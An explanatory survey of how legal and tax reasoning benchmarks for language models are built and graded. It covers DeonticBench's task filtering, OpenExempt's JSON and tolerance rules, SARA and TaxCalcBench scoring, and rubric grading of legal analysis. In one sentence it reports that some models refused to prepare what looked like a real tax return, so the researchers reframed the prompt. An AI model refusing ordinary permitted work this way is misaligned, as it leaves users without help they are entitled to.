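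3. If it fails, o3 gets its code back with the output and tries again.
4. After a second failure, the researchers discard the task.

Experts checked a random sample from an early batch for missing rules and distorted facts. The researchers then used some of the approved programs as examples for the rest. Most programs therefore passed the automatic test but were never reviewed by experts, although the project page lists all of them as "verified".

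The test is fairly strong when the answer is a dollar amount, since a program that prints $1,166 for Linda has probably handled her bags correctly. It is weak for yes-or-no questions, because a program that printed an answer at random would pass within two attempts 75% of the time. The second attempt is even easier if the first program ran properly and answered "no", because being asked to try again is a strong hint that the key is "yes".

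The program for the delivery bond passed the test with faulty logic. Here is one of its rules, with shortened names:

```
defect_is_no_defence :-
    notice_lacked_time_or_place,
    obligor_cites_pereira,
    obligor_claims_notice_invalid.
```

*Pereira v. Sessions* is the Supreme Court case the obligor relied on. Under this rule, the program concludes that the defect in the notice is no defence simply because the obligor raised it as one. It needs this conclusion to find a substantial violation, so it would find none if the obligor had never mentioned the notice. It would still print "Dismissed", because another rule accepts the appeal only if the obligor produced the foreign national. The program does not use good faith or attempts to comply, two of the factors in the law section.

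The Michigan program has a similar fault. It answers "yes" if any supplied statute gives a municipal court jurisdiction over eviction proceedings, and leaves out the condition that the district court is not operating. Its answer matches the key, but would be the same even if that condition were never met anywhere in the state.

The test also cannot detect errors in its answer key. If the database's researchers had misread a statute, a program that repeated their mistake would pass and a correct one would fail.

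### The missing housing questions

Zheng and colleagues had 6,853 housing questions with statutes, and DeonticBench has 5,314. The discard rule probably explains the 1,539 missing questions, though some may have been lost when human reviewers removed unclear cases while choosing the hard subsets. The DeonticBench paper doesn't report how many questions were dropped at each stage.

The other inherited parts kept all their items, 376 tax cases and 300 airline tasks, although o3 had solved only 75 of the 100 tax computations with its own Prolog in the experiments by Jurayj and colleagues. The rest must have needed a second attempt, good examples or human repair. Either the housing questions received less of this help or many of them could not be answered from the attached statutes.

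If the discard rule explains the whole loss, o3 failed twice on 22% of the housing questions. Some of these presumably had wrong answer keys or irrelevant statutes, so removing them improved the benchmark, but others may have been sound questions that were too hard for o3. Random answers would have kept 75% of the questions, close to the 78% that survived, so the survival rate is no evidence that o3's programs are right. It doesn't show that o3 was guessing either, because the programs could also fail by crashing.

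### Choosing tasks that models failed

Dou and colleagues consider the hard subsets the most useful part of the benchmark, because running thousands of mostly easy tasks is expensive and hides differences between models. To find potentially hard tasks, they had o3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each write two programs for every task and selected those where at least one of the six programs failed. People then removed noisy and ambiguous cases. The researchers kept some of the remaining tasks as the hard subsets and returned the others to the main set for training.

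One failure among six programs is a low threshold for calling a task hard. If each program had an independent 90% chance of being right, 47% of tasks would have at least one failure. Some tasks in the hard subsets may therefore be ordinary ones that a model failed by chance.

Choosing tasks that models failed lowers scores by design, most of all for the three models whose failures were used. GPT-5.1 outscored GPT-5.2 on most of the hard subsets. Dou and colleagues take this as a sign that stronger general reasoning does not carry over to these tasks. But the tasks were chosen partly based on GPT-5.2's failures and not on GPT-5.1's, which would put GPT-5.2 at a disadvantage even if the two were equally good.

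Selecting questions that models fail also picks up questions with wrong answer keys. A model that reads the law correctly will be marked wrong on these, so nearly all of them become candidates for the hard subset. If only 2% of the 5,314 housing questions had wrong keys, that would be 106 questions, more than the 78 in the whole hard subset. The human reviewers would have to catch almost all of them to keep the subset accurate.

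The hard housing questions also have shorter statutes, averaging 588 tokens compared with 2,219 for all housing questions, and their reference programs are half as long. In the other four parts, the hard tasks have longer programs than average, as expected. Short statutes should be easier to apply, so these housing questions may be hard because the relevant provision is missing.

### Scores on the hard subsets

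The table shows the best result on each hard subset among the eight general-purpose models that Dou and colleagues tested. The first and third rows give accuracy, and the others give macro-F1.

| Part | Best score | Model and method | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax computations | 44.4 | o3, Prolog without examples | 28.6–60.0 |
| Tax claims | 70.0 | Claude Sonnet 4.5, direct | 53.0–85.6 |
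| Airline fees | 90.8 | o3, Prolog with examples | 83.8–96.3 |
| Housing | 46.8 | GPT-5.1, Prolog with examples | 36.0–57.9 |
| Immigration | 71.5 | GPT-5.1, direct | 55.1–88.1 |

The housing score of 46.6 in the paper's abstract is GPT-4.1's. In a separate test of coding models, GPT-5.2-Codex scored slightly higher, with 45.8% on tax computations and 95.5% on airline fees.

Most of these intervals are too wide to rank the leading models. Sampling error is enough to explain the width, although Dou and colleagues suggest that it reflects more than small samples. For a score near 45%, sampling error is about 16 points either way with 35 tasks and 11 points with 78, which matches the table.

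Worked examples raised o3's score on airline fees from 18.5% to 90.8% but lowered its score on tax computations from 44.4% to 15.2%. This is likely because all airline tasks use the same rules, so a model can copy most of the example program and change the bag details, whereas a tax program encodes only the rules that its own taxpayer needs. The published example for a widow named Alice includes the tax brackets for surviving spouses, so a model that imitated it for a single person would have the wrong brackets or none.

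Some low scores seem to come from the way the researchers asked for the answer. For example, GPT-5.1 scored 15.9% for direct answers to the hard tax computations. In the study by Kordjamshidi and colleagues, it scored 82.3% on almost the full set, which means about 17 errors. Even if all of those errors and the four untested cases were among the 35 hard ones, GPT-5.1 should have scored 40% on them.

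Models that read the statutes and answered the hard housing questions directly scored between 17.4 and 32.1, well below the 40 to 50 that random guessing would normally score. They may share a misreading, or the answer keys may not follow from the statutes supplied. Programs did better, at 33.4 to 46.8, although the researchers had chosen these questions because programs failed on them. Housing questions in general are not this hard, since Zheng and colleagues had found that even the small model GPT-4o mini got 71.7% right on their full set with statutes that a search program had retrieved.

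### Types of error

Dou and colleagues compared failed programs with the reference programs, using the hard tasks on which GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and o3 failed every time. The main cause differed from part to part:

- On tax computations, 42% to 52% of errors came from wrong facts, such as an incorrect filing status.
- On tax claims, about half came from applying the wrong rule and most of the others from wrong facts.
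- On airline fees, 75% to 100% were numerical, a category that includes choosing the wrong free bags.
- On housing, 94% to 97% came from the wrong rule.
- On immigration appeals, the wrong rule caused 77% of errors without worked examples. With examples, wrong rules and programming mistakes each caused about 42%.

These categories depend on the reference programs being right. A model that included Michigan's condition about the district court would differ from the reference and could be counted as using the wrong rule. The housing percentages are consistent with a group of 31 questions. Three models missed these questions on every attempt, so their answer keys most need checking by hand.

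After training on the reference programs, the open model Qwen2.5-32B improved from 15.9% to as much as 60.4% on the hard airline tasks, with worked examples in the prompt. It never reached 10% on the hard tax computations.

### Looking up the statutes

In all these experiments, the statutes were in the prompt. For *DAR*, a follow-up study from June 2026, four of the same researchers put the statutes in a file instead. The model received only the facts and the question. It could use ordinary computer commands to search the file and read parts of it, and it could also run Python. The software that carries out such commands and returns the results is called a *harness*. The researchers used the hard subsets other than housing and gave each attempt ten minutes.

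With a harness called Terminus-KIRA, GPT-5.2 doubled its score on tax computations, Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 36% to 54%, and GPT-5.1 from 54% to 69%. The paper's headline result is that such frontier models gain while open models get worse. The detailed scores are more mixed. Each cell gives the direct score followed by the score with Terminus-KIRA:

| Model | Tax computations | Airline fees | Tax claims | Immigration |
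|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 30.3 → 60.0 | 2.5 → 36.3 | 59.7 → 56.9 | 77.9 → 71.3 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 52.8 → 77.1 | 19.2 → 0.0 | 78.2 → 90.6 | 72.7 → 77.8 |
| Kimi K2 | 8.4 → 22.9 | 9.0 → 5.0 | 68.4 → 88.5 | 51.8 → 66.8 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 37.0 → 20.0 | 15.0 → 5.0 | 75.3 → 82.3 | 78.0 → 76.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 34.0 → 11.4 | 13.7 → 1.3 | 74.0 → 82.9 | 47.7 → 71.8 |

An open model, Qwen3.5-397B, scored highest on tax computations. All four open models in the table improved on tax claims, and GPT-5.2 did not. The airline fee results fit the headline claim best, but Kimi K2's direct score there may have a misplaced decimal point. The April paper gives 0.9% for that score, and Kimi K2's other three direct scores are the same in both places.

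The time limit accounts for some of the losses. With Terminus-KIRA, 25% of the open models' attempts ran out of time and counted as wrong, compared with under 2% for the proprietary models. A slow server could have caused some of these timeouts. But timeouts don't explain the open models' low scores on airline fees with an older harness, Terminus-2. None of them scored above 4%, though only 3% of the open models' attempts with that harness timed out.

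Looking things up also took many tokens. With Terminus-2, Qwen3.5-122B averaged 401,000 per attempt, roughly four times as many as the frontier models. The tax statutes, the longest in the benchmark, have only about 6,100 tokens, but the total grows because the model processes the whole exchange again after every command.

The statutes are short enough to fit in a prompt, so searching them may not explain the improvement. The harness also let models calculate in Python and check their work before submitting it, and GPT-5.2 gained only on the two tasks that require arithmetic. Giving models the same tools with the statutes still in the prompt would separate the effect of searching from that of calculating and checking.

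The direct scores are unstable. On the hard airline tasks, GPT-5.1 scored 28.4% in April and 86.3% in June, while GPT-5.2 fell from 29.9% to 2.5%. GPT-5.1's increase was larger than any gain from a harness in the study.

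## Grading structured answers automatically

A model's score also depends on the program that grades its replies. The benchmarks described so far ask for a label, an amount or a schedule in a fixed format, so nobody has to read the answers. But the program still has to find the answer in what may be pages of reasoning and check whether it means the same as the answer key.

### From a reply to an answer

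OpenExempt has one of the more elaborate graders because its replies can be long schedules of exemptions. Servantez and colleagues describe these steps:

1. The grader keeps only the text after the marker "FINAL ANSWER:".
2. It parses that text. On the four tasks that involve property, the text must be valid JSON, a strict notation for structured data.
3. It normalizes the citations by ignoring capitals and trimming the ends.
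4. It matches the model's descriptions of the assets with those in the case.
5. It compares the result with the answer key or, for a full schedule, checks whether the schedule is valid and protects enough.

The marker lets a model reason at any length before it answers. The reasoning could also contain the marker, for example if the model repeats its instructions, so a grader should use the last occurrence.

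JSON is easy for a program to read but unforgiving. An answer about a debtor's ring might look like this:

```
{"silver ring": ["11 U.S.C. § 522(d)(5)", "11 U.S.C. § 522(d)(4)"]}
```

A reply that is missing its last brace cannot be parsed. The sample answers in OpenExempt's prompts, as printed in the paper, have no braces, so a model that copied them exactly would fail. The braces probably disappeared in typesetting, since very few replies failed to parse.

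The citation step, as described, handles only small differences. The answer "11 USC 522(d)(5)", without the periods and section sign, would identify the right exemption but not match the key. The prompt makes this less likely by showing a citation in the expected form.

Asset names need a looser comparison because models tend to shorten them. The grader uses RapidFuzz, a text-matching library, to compare the shorter description with the most similar stretch of the longer one and give a score out of 100. A score of at least 90 counts as a match. "Small mountain cabin" therefore scores 100 against "small mountain cabin used year-round as the principal residence". But "2015 Honda Civic" and "2016 Honda Civic" also match, with a score of about 94. If a debtor owned both cars, the grader would have to pick the closest match rather than the first one to reach 90.

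### Unreadable replies

Of the replies that had to be in JSON, 756 (0.75%) were malformed. Gemma 3 had the highest rate, at 2.54%, followed by Llama 4 Maverick (2.22%), Gemini 2.5 Flash (1.96%) and Llama 4 Scout (1.50%). These four models produced 641 of the 756. GPT-5 produced two and Claude Sonnet 4 one.

Servantez and colleagues count malformed replies as wrong. One reason is that the prompt states the format, and software that relied on the reply could not use a malformed one. A fixed rule also stops researchers from deciding case by case which replies to accept despite formatting errors. The objection is that a missing bracket has nothing to do with law, yet a schedule that is correct to the dollar but missing a bracket gets the same zero as one that applies the wrong state's exemptions.

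How malformed replies are scored matters little in OpenExempt. If every malformed reply from Gemma 3 had been correct, its average score on these tasks would have risen by only about 0.025. The effect could be larger on a single task if the failures were concentrated there, as they might be on the longest schedules. Some failures may not be formatting mistakes, because the researchers capped replies at 16,384 tokens and a model still reasoning at that point would not have given a final answer.

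By contrast, Hu, Chen and colleagues (2026) used ChatGPT-3.5 to convert replies on three tasks into valid JSON before grading them. Their benchmark, *TaxPraBen*, tested 19 models on Chinese tax practice. In one item, a company wants to reduce its tax for a year with large repair costs. The answer key contains a plan, written as text, and four amounts, including the tax before the plan (1,483) and after it (725). The plan is to delay part of the work so that it does not count as a major repair and the company can deduct the cost at once. The grader requires the amounts to match exactly and scores the text by its similarity in meaning to the key.

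Repairing replies keeps formatting from affecting the score, but the repairing model can change the answer. If a reply discussed several possible amounts without settling on one, ChatGPT might pick the right one. Researchers can guard against this by publishing scores with and without repair, which would also show how much formatting lowered each model's score.

### Partial credit for lists

When the answer is a list, OpenExempt's grader calculates an F1 score for each item and then averages over the items. The key for Luis Gonzalez, the debtor who moved from Pennsylvania to Arizona, is "Federal, Pennsylvania". Here is what several possible answers would earn:

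| Answer | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal, Pennsylvania | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Federal, Oregon, Pennsylvania | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Pennsylvania | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Federal, Oregon | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| All six jurisdictions | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Arizona | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

F1 can reward hedging. Suppose a model correctly identifies that a debtor may use the federal list but does not determine whether the other correct answer is Oregon or Pennsylvania. Naming all three guarantees a score of 0.80. Naming only one state along with the federal list scores 1.00 if the state is right and 0.50 if it is wrong, so it gives a higher expected score only if the chosen state is more than 60% likely to be right. The hedged answer is useless as legal advice, because the debtor can use only one state's exemptions. Requiring an exact match would remove the incentive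 to hedge, but it would also remove partial credit, so "Pennsylvania" would score no higher than "Arizona".

On the tasks that match exemptions with assets, the grader scores each asset, then averages those scores within the case. In the item about Megha and Dalia Joshi, three exemptions each cover the speaker, the cat and the wall hanging, and two cover the pistol. A model that omitted only the federal wildcard for each asset would score 0.80 on each of the first three and 0.67 on the pistol, for an average of 0.77. Averaging this way keeps assets with many exemptions from dominating the score.

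### How close an amount must be

An amount can be nearly right, so a grader needs a tolerance. In SARA, Holzenberger and colleagues accept an answer if it is off by less than $5,000 or less than 10% of the correct tax, whichever limit is larger. Dou and colleagues allow a difference of $1 in DeonticBench. OpenExempt allows 5%, with a small adjustment. The table shows which whole-dollar answers each rule would accept, using the formulas as the papers print them:

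| Correct amount | SARA | DeonticBench | OpenExempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | up to $4,999 | $0 or $1 | $1 only |
| $750 | up to $5,749 | $749–$751 | $714–$788 |
| $4,000 | up to $8,999 | $3,999–$4,001 | $3,801–$4,201 |
| $62,000 | $55,801–$68,199 | $61,999–$62,001 | $58,901–$65,101 |

SARA's rule for grading tax amounts comes from section 6662(d) of the Internal Revenue Code, under which taxpayers can face a penalty if they understate their tax by more than the larger of 10% and $5,000. This threshold was never meant to define a correct return. If Alice owes $4,000 and a model answers $0, the answer counts as correct, as it would for anyone who owes less than $5,000.

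A wide tolerance also helps a model that guesses. A guess of $11,023 counts as correct for any tax between about $6,000 and $16,000, and it scored 20% on SARA's test set. Later studies of SARA mostly used stricter rules.

A numerical tolerance should be large enough to accept rounding differences but small enough to reject legal mistakes. For Linda, the airline passenger with four bags to check, the correct total is $1,166. A model that overlooks the best use of her free bags gets $1,236, which is 6% too high. DeonticBench's rule rejects that answer, and a 5% tolerance would narrowly reject it, but the 10% tolerance that Sadowski and Chudziak used in their tax experiments would accept it.

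The first row of the table looks wrong for OpenExempt, and the cause is the formula in the paper:

| predicted / (key + 1) − 1 | < 0.05

The 1 added to the key in the denominator prevents division by zero, but it also makes the formula reject exact answers for every key up to $19. If the key is $0 and the model answers $0, the left side is |0/1 − 1| = 1, so the correct answer fails, while an answer of $1 passes. If the key and the answer are both $19, the left side is |19/20 − 1| = 0.05, which fails because it has to be smaller than 0.05.

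The published scores suggest that the actual grader works differently and does not fail every correct answer of zero. Zero is a common answer to questions about how much property stays unprotected. Xiao and Cai recalculated the federal totals for part of a set of 100 married couples and found 49 cases where the total was zero. The benchmark's questions about unprotected totals use cases generated with the same settings, and GPT-5 scored 0.917 on them when the prompt named the available jurisdictions. If the grader failed every correct zero, a perfect model would lose half the credit on about half of these questions and score at most about 0.76.

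The formula in the paper is therefore probably a misprint. Dividing the difference between the two amounts by the key plus 1 would accept a correct answer of zero and give nearly the same results for large amounts. Anyone reusing the rule should check the released code first.

DeonticBench's rule has a similar quirk. When a program crashes or prints nothing usable, the grader records the answer as −$1, which should make it wrong. But the printed rule accepts answers within $1 of the correct one, so a crash would count as correct when the taxpayer owes nothing. Five of SARA's 100 computations have an answer of $0. Probably none of them is in the hard subset, because Qwen3-Coder-Next, a coding model, scored exactly zero there with both kinds of Prolog prompt, and a single crash on a $0 case would have earned it some credit.

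### More than one right schedule

In one OpenExempt item, Tobias and Leon Fischer filed for bankruptcy on January 10, 2024. They live in a mountain cabin worth $49,500 and own boots ($225), hearing aids ($1,425), a gold engagement band ($770), an oxygen concentrator ($3,250) and curtains ($280). The model must write the schedule that leaves the least property unprotected, using either federal or Oregon exemptions.

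The key uses federal law and protects everything. It divides the cabin between two exemptions:

```
11 U.S.C. § 522(d)(5)    30850
11 U.S.C. § 522(d)(1)    18650
```

The first is the wildcard and the second is the home exemption. In January 2024, the home exemption was $27,900 for one debtor and $55,800 for a couple filing together. It alone could have covered the whole cabin. The solver instead used up the couple's entire wildcard of $30,850, which consists of $2,950 plus up to $27,900 of unused home exemption.

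This division is odd but legal, because after claiming $18,650 under the home exemption, the Fischers have $37,150 of it left, which is more than the wildcard requires. They could also claim any other amount up to $49,500 under the home exemption and cover the rest with the wildcard. Counting only whole dollars, the cabin alone has 30,851 correct answers.

A bankruptcy lawyer would probably use the home exemption for the whole cabin, which would leave the Fischers some of the wildcard in case they had forgotten to list something or the band turned out to be worth much more than $770. OpenExempt treats the two schedules as equally good because both protect everything.

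OpenExempt's grader checks whether the claims are valid and how much they protect in total, because a grader that compared replies with the key would reject the lawyer's answer. That answer lacks one of the two citations and claims $49,500 under the home exemption, where the key has $18,650.

The grader has to check both the total and the validity of the claims. If it checked only the total, a model could get full credit for claiming the cabin under the jewelry exemption. A validity check alone would accept an answer that claims one dollar of each asset, which breaks no rule but leaves nearly everything to the creditors.

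To check a schedule fully, a grader has to confirm that:

- all the exemptions come from one jurisdiction that the debtor may use;
- each exemption covers the kind of property it is applied to;
- the claims for an asset do not add up to more than its value;
- the claims under each exemption stay within its limits, including limits per item and on the number of items;
- exemptions that depend on each other, such as the wildcard and the home exemption, do not use the same dollars twice.

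OpenExempt's grader can check a model's answer using the same case data and encoded statutes that produced the answer key. This saves work, but an error in the encoding then affects both the key and the grading. If an encoded statute set a couple's car exemption too low, the solver would produce a worse schedule than the law permits, and the grader could reject a model's better schedule as invalid.

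The tolerance can also let wrong answers pass. If a grader allowed a 5% error in the amount protected, it would accept a schedule that left out the Fischers' hearing aids and the band, which are together worth $2,195, or about 4% of their $55,450 in property. Applying the tolerance to the unprotected amount would avoid this, since the best result there is $0 and 5% of $0 is $0.

### Tax returns line by line

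A completed tax return lets a grader check many of the steps that lead to the final amount. In *TaxCalcBench*, Bock, Molisee and colleagues (2025) had models fill in Form 1040, the main US income tax return, for 51 invented taxpayers. The researchers work for Column Tax, a tax software company, and took the cases from its software tests. The cases are all fairly simple federal returns for 2024, covering wages, self-employment income, investments and some common credits.

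TaxCalcBench gave the models every fact they needed, such as the amounts on each employer's wage statement. The prompt described the lines of Form 1040, but the models had to know most of the tax rules already, so the researchers tested only models whose training data reached into 2025. The benchmark therefore measures recall of the law as well as its application, unlike SARA, where the statutes can go in the prompt.

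The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) expects electronic returns in a format whose specification was too long for the models' prompts, so the models instead wrote one line of text for each line of the form, with its number, an explanation and an amount. The prompt described the task as testing tax software because some models had refused to prepare what looked like a real return.

The grader compares the most important lines with the output of Column Tax's software. A return is correct under the strict rule if every one of these lines matches, and under the lenient rule if every line is within $5. These were the results in July 2025:

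| Model | Returns, strict | Returns, within $5 | Lines, strict | Lines, within $5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 32.4% | 52.0% | 81.2% | 86.1% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 27.5% | 42.7% | 78.3% | 82.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 26.0% | 41.2% | 77.9% | 81.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 23.0% | 38.2% | 77.4% | 81.4% |

All four models are now several generations old. In 2026, the programs that Han and colleagues built from tax forms correctly computed 51 held-out returns, possibly these same 51. That result does not show how well a current model would fill in the form directly.

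The $5 allowance raises the scores so much mainly because of one line. Line 16 is the tax on the taxpayer's income, and people with less than $100,000 of taxable income must look it up in a printed table. In one case, a head of household has a taxable income of $26,000. Claude Opus 4 calculated the tax from the brackets:

$16,550 × 10% + $9,450 × 12% = $2,789

The table gives $2,792 for all incomes from $26,000 up to $26,050. That is the tax on $26,025, the middle of the band. The model used the right rates and made no arithmetic mistake, but its answer was $3 off, so the return failed the strict test.

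Bock and colleagues say that only the strict score matters, because the IRS expects exact returns. The lenient score is a more useful test of whether a model understands the tax rules, although its $5 tolerance is slightly too small. An income at the edge of a band is $25 from the middle, which changes the tax by $3 at a 12% rate but by $5.50 at 22%, so some models that knew the brackets perfectly would fail the lenient test too.

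The percentage of correct returns is much lower than the percentage of correct lines because one wrong line fails the whole return. Errors also tend to occur together, since a wrong amount early in the form carries into the lines that use it. If errors were independent, a model that got 81% of lines right would get fewer than a third of returns right even if each return had only six lines, and the grader surely checks more than six.

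In one such case, Gemini 2.5 Flash had to work out a credit for health insurance. It used a federal poverty level of $15,060 instead of $14,580 and mixed up lines on the credit's form. The taxpayer should have repaid $69, but the model got a different amount, which made the main return wrong from line 17 on. A line-by-line score counts every later line that includes this amount as another error, even if the model added everything up correctly. A grader could avoid this by recalculating the later lines from the model's own earlier amounts, as teachers often do when marking mathematics exams.

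The researchers ran each model four times on every return. The share of returns a model got right in every run fell as they counted more runs, so some correct returns were partly due to luck.

### Scoring abstentions

Dou and colleagues count abstentions as errors. For yes-or-no questions, their grader replaces a missing answer with the opposite of the correct one.

Replacing an abstention with the opposite of the correct answer lowers the score more than leaving it blank. Suppose the correct answer is "yes" for ten questions and "no" for ten others, and a model gets eight of each right and abstains on the other four. With the opposite answers filled in, its macro-F1 is 0.80. If the grader left the abstentions blank, the score would be 0.89, because blanks lower recall but not precision.

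If a benchmark scores an abstention the same as an error, guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it. That scoring makes sense if someone needs an answer to every question, but less so if a person can take over the difficult cases. Dou and colleagues found that models abstained more when they wrote Prolog and made more errors when they answered directly. They suggest using a small model when it is confident and passing the remaining cases to a stronger one.

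### The price of an error

Jurayj and colleagues compare errors and abstentions by what they would cost a taxpayer. They imagine a company that prepares tax returns with a language model and pays for its mistakes. The *break-even price* is the average cost per return, so the company would have to charge at least that much:

price = (c₁ + c₂ + … + c_N) / N

N is the number of returns, and the cost c of each one depends on the model's answer:

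- If the answer is too high, the cost is the whole excess.
- If it is too low by more than the larger of $5,000 and 10% of the correct tax, the cost is a penalty of 20% of the shortfall.
- If the model abstains, the cost is $270, the average that Americans spend on filing their taxes according to the IRS.
- Otherwise the cost is zero.

For a taxpayer who owes $20,000, the formula gives:

| Answer | Difference | Cost |
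|---|---|---|
| $21,000 | $1,000 too high | $1,000 |
| $16,000 | $4,000 too low | $0 |
| $13,000 | $7,000 too low | 20% of $7,000 = $1,400 |
| None | – | $270 |

If these were a company's only four returns, its break-even price would be $2,670 / 4 = $667.50.

Ranking systems by price gives a very different order from ranking them by accuracy. These are some of the results for SARA's 100 tax computations, with two simple strategies for comparison:

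| Model and method | Correct / wrong / abstained | Break-even price |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, encoded statutes | 86 / 9 / 5 | $15.78 |
| o3, own Prolog | 75 / 15 / 10 | $47.43 |
| GPT-5, own Prolog | 53 / 13 / 34 | $122.72 |
| GPT-4.1, encoded statutes | 87 / 8 / 5 | $247.99 |
| Always abstain | 0 / 0 / 100 | $270.00 |
| GPT-5, direct answer | 76 / 24 / 0 | $299.11 |
| GPT-4.1, direct answer | 48 / 52 / 0 | $532.84 |
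| o3, direct answer | 56 / 44 / 0 | $6,431.84 |
| Always answer $0 | 5 / 95 / 0 | $16,227.11 |

When they answer directly, o3 gets 56 cases right and GPT-4.1 gets 48, but o3's price is twelve times as high. o3's errors cost about $14,600 each on average, compared with about $1,000 for GPT-4.1's. The 90% confidence intervals for the two prices do not overlap, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

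All three models that answered directly had a higher price than a system that always abstains. For GPT-5, the difference may be due to chance, since its price has a margin of error of $288. GPT-5's estimated price fell by more than half when it wrote its own Prolog, even though it got fewer cases right.

The formula also shows when checking an answer twice is worthwhile. Accepting GPT-4.1's answers only when its direct calculation matched the result from encoded statutes removed every error but led to 53 abstentions, for a price of 53 × $270 / 100 = $143.10. Running the encoded method twice and accepting only matching answers left five errors and 14 abstentions, for a price of $40.08. This price is lower because the five errors cost less than sending another 39 taxpayers to a professional.

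Comparing two answers from the same model helps less if the model repeats its mistakes. When o3 answered directly twice, its answers agreed on 58 cases, but 17 of these were wrong, and the price was still $3,472.

The price leaves out the cost of running the models, which Jurayj and colleagues put at under $1 per question. It also leaves out the work of translating the statutes and example cases into Prolog, which a company would have to pay for to use the cheapest system in the table.

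A more serious weakness is that small understatements do not raise the break-even price. A system that subtracted $4,999 from every correct tax bill would have a break-even price of zero, the same as a perfect one, even though real taxpayers would still owe the missing money. Jurayj and colleagues also assume that using a language model does not count as negligence, which the same section of the Code penalizes.

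By contrast, the formula counts the full amount of an overstatement as a cost, as if nobody noticed the mistake and got a refund. A company that tuned its system to this formula would bias it towards answers that are slightly too low.

The average also depends heavily on a few rich taxpayers. In SARA's original data, the largest tax bill is $2,242,833. Answering $0 in that case incurs a penalty of about $449,000, which adds $4,486 to the average for 100 cases, more than a quarter of the price of always answering $0. The most extreme example is the open model Llama 3.3, which had a price of $252,028 with its own Prolog. The margin of error was $414,050, so the estimate is of little use for comparing it with other models.

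## Grading written legal analysis

A grader who checks only the conclusion gives full credit to a correct answer even when the reasoning is wrong. Suppose a model correctly concludes that Nora does not count as married for 2023, but gives as its reason that her husband Paul moved out. Under section 7703, moving out does not make a couple legally separated, and Paul's absence counts only if two other conditions are also met.

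*Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) compared conclusions with reasoning on cases from the European Court of Human Rights. A model predicted 77% to 82% of the outcomes correctly, depending on the prompt. But the court had found a violation in 77% of the cases, so always answering "violation" would have done about as well. How fully the model covered the court's reasoning was almost uncorrelated (0.08) with whether its prediction was right.

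Sound answers can also differ. For example, if Paul had only gone abroad for a job, lawyers could disagree about whether he was still a member of the household. In *SoK*, a survey of how people and models grade legal writing, Nagl (2026) explains that under German examination law, an examiner may give a weakly argued solution fewer points but may not mark a defensible and consistently argued one as wrong. Even writers who agree on everything can word their answers very differently, so *GPBam* (2026), a benchmark of German public law exams, uses language models as graders instead of comparing texts word by word.

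### LegalBench's two marks

Guha and colleagues released LegalBench in 2023 and graded reasoning separately from conclusions. Its 162 tasks, drawn from 36 data sources, cover six types of legal reasoning. Four types follow the steps of IRAC: *issue-spotting*, *rule-recall*, *rule-application* and *rule-conclusion*. The model must explain how the facts lead to the outcome in rule-application tasks, but only state the outcome in rule-conclusion tasks. The other two types are *interpretation*, working out what a legal text means, and *rhetorical understanding*, recognising what an argument is meant to do.

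In one example, a company called BusinessMart sells mostly in Texas, has a factory in Florida and has its headquarters in California, where its chief executive and board work. The task is to identify its principal place of business. The Supreme Court has held that this is the place from which a company's senior officers direct it, so the answer is California.

Explanations in the rule-application tasks get separate marks for correctness and analysis. An explanation is marked incorrect if it misstates the rule or the facts or reaches the wrong outcome. The analysis mark requires inferences from the facts that matter under the rule. An explanation that gives only the Supreme Court's rule and the answer "California" contains no error, but it gets no mark for analysis because it doesn't state that the chief executive and the board are senior officers and that they work in California.

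A person has to read each explanation to award these marks, and most later comparisons of models on LegalBench report only accuracy. The testing company Vals AI runs a LegalBench leaderboard. On October 13, 2026, Claude Fable 5 was first with 88.56%, followed by Claude Fable 5.1 with 88.51% and Gemini 4 Argon with 88.30%. Twenty models were within three points of the top, including GPT-5, which dates from 2025.

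A benchmark is nearly saturated when strong models' scores are so close that it hardly distinguishes them. The highest achievable score may also be well below 100%, because some of the answers still marked wrong are debatable. One LegalBench question asks where the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure describe notice requirements. Rules 4 and 5 both deal with notice, but only Rule 4, which covers the first notice of a lawsuit, counts as correct.

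### A rubric for Nora's case

Newer benchmarks mostly grade written answers with a *rubric*, a list of points that a grader checks one by one. Suppose a model writes this about Nora:

> Nora was still married on December 31, 2023, the date that counts under the general rule. But the law makes an exception for spouses who live apart. To qualify, she must file a separate return, provide a home for a child she can deduct, pay over half the household's cost, and have a spouse who was absent for the last six months. Nora filed separately, her son lived with her all year, and she could deduct him. She paid most of the household's costs. Paul left in May, which also made the couple legally separated. Nora therefore does not count as married.

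A lawyer might have written this rubric for the case:

| Criterion | Points | This answer |
|---|---|---|
| Issue: sees that the exception may apply | 5 | 5 |
| Rule: gives the year-end test | 10 | 10 |
| Rule: gives the three conditions of the exception | 15 | 15 |
| Application: checks the return, the child's home and the deduction | 20 | 20 |
| Application: compares Nora's $21,000 with half of $30,000 | 20 | 0 |
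| Application: finds that Paul left before July 1 | 20 | 20 |
| Conclusion: Nora does not count as married | 10 | 10 |
| Penalty: treats moving out as a legal separation | −20 | −20 |
| Total | 100 | 60 |

The answer scores 60%, although its conclusion is right. Most of the points are for applying the law to the facts, as in *LegalReasonBench*, a benchmark of long legal assignments from micro1, a company that sells training data to AI developers. The score is also calculated as in *LegalReasonBench*, by subtracting penalties from the points earned and dividing the result by the positive points available, with a minimum of zero.

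Under a stricter *all-pass* rule, an answer passes only if it meets every criterion and incurs no penalty, so the answer about Nora fails. If the model wrote a second answer that earned all 100 points, its average credit over the two would be 80%, but its all-pass rate would be 50%. The gap grows with the length of the rubric. LegalReasonBench has a median of 16 criteria per assignment, and a model with an independent 95% chance of meeting each criterion would meet all 16 only 44% of the time.

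Average credit is better for comparing models, since an all-pass rule would give all eight models in the original LegalReasonBench report a score of zero on its full cases. An all-pass rule is more useful to a client who needs to know whether someone has to check the work, but under that rule missing a trivial point counts as much as missing the decisive one.

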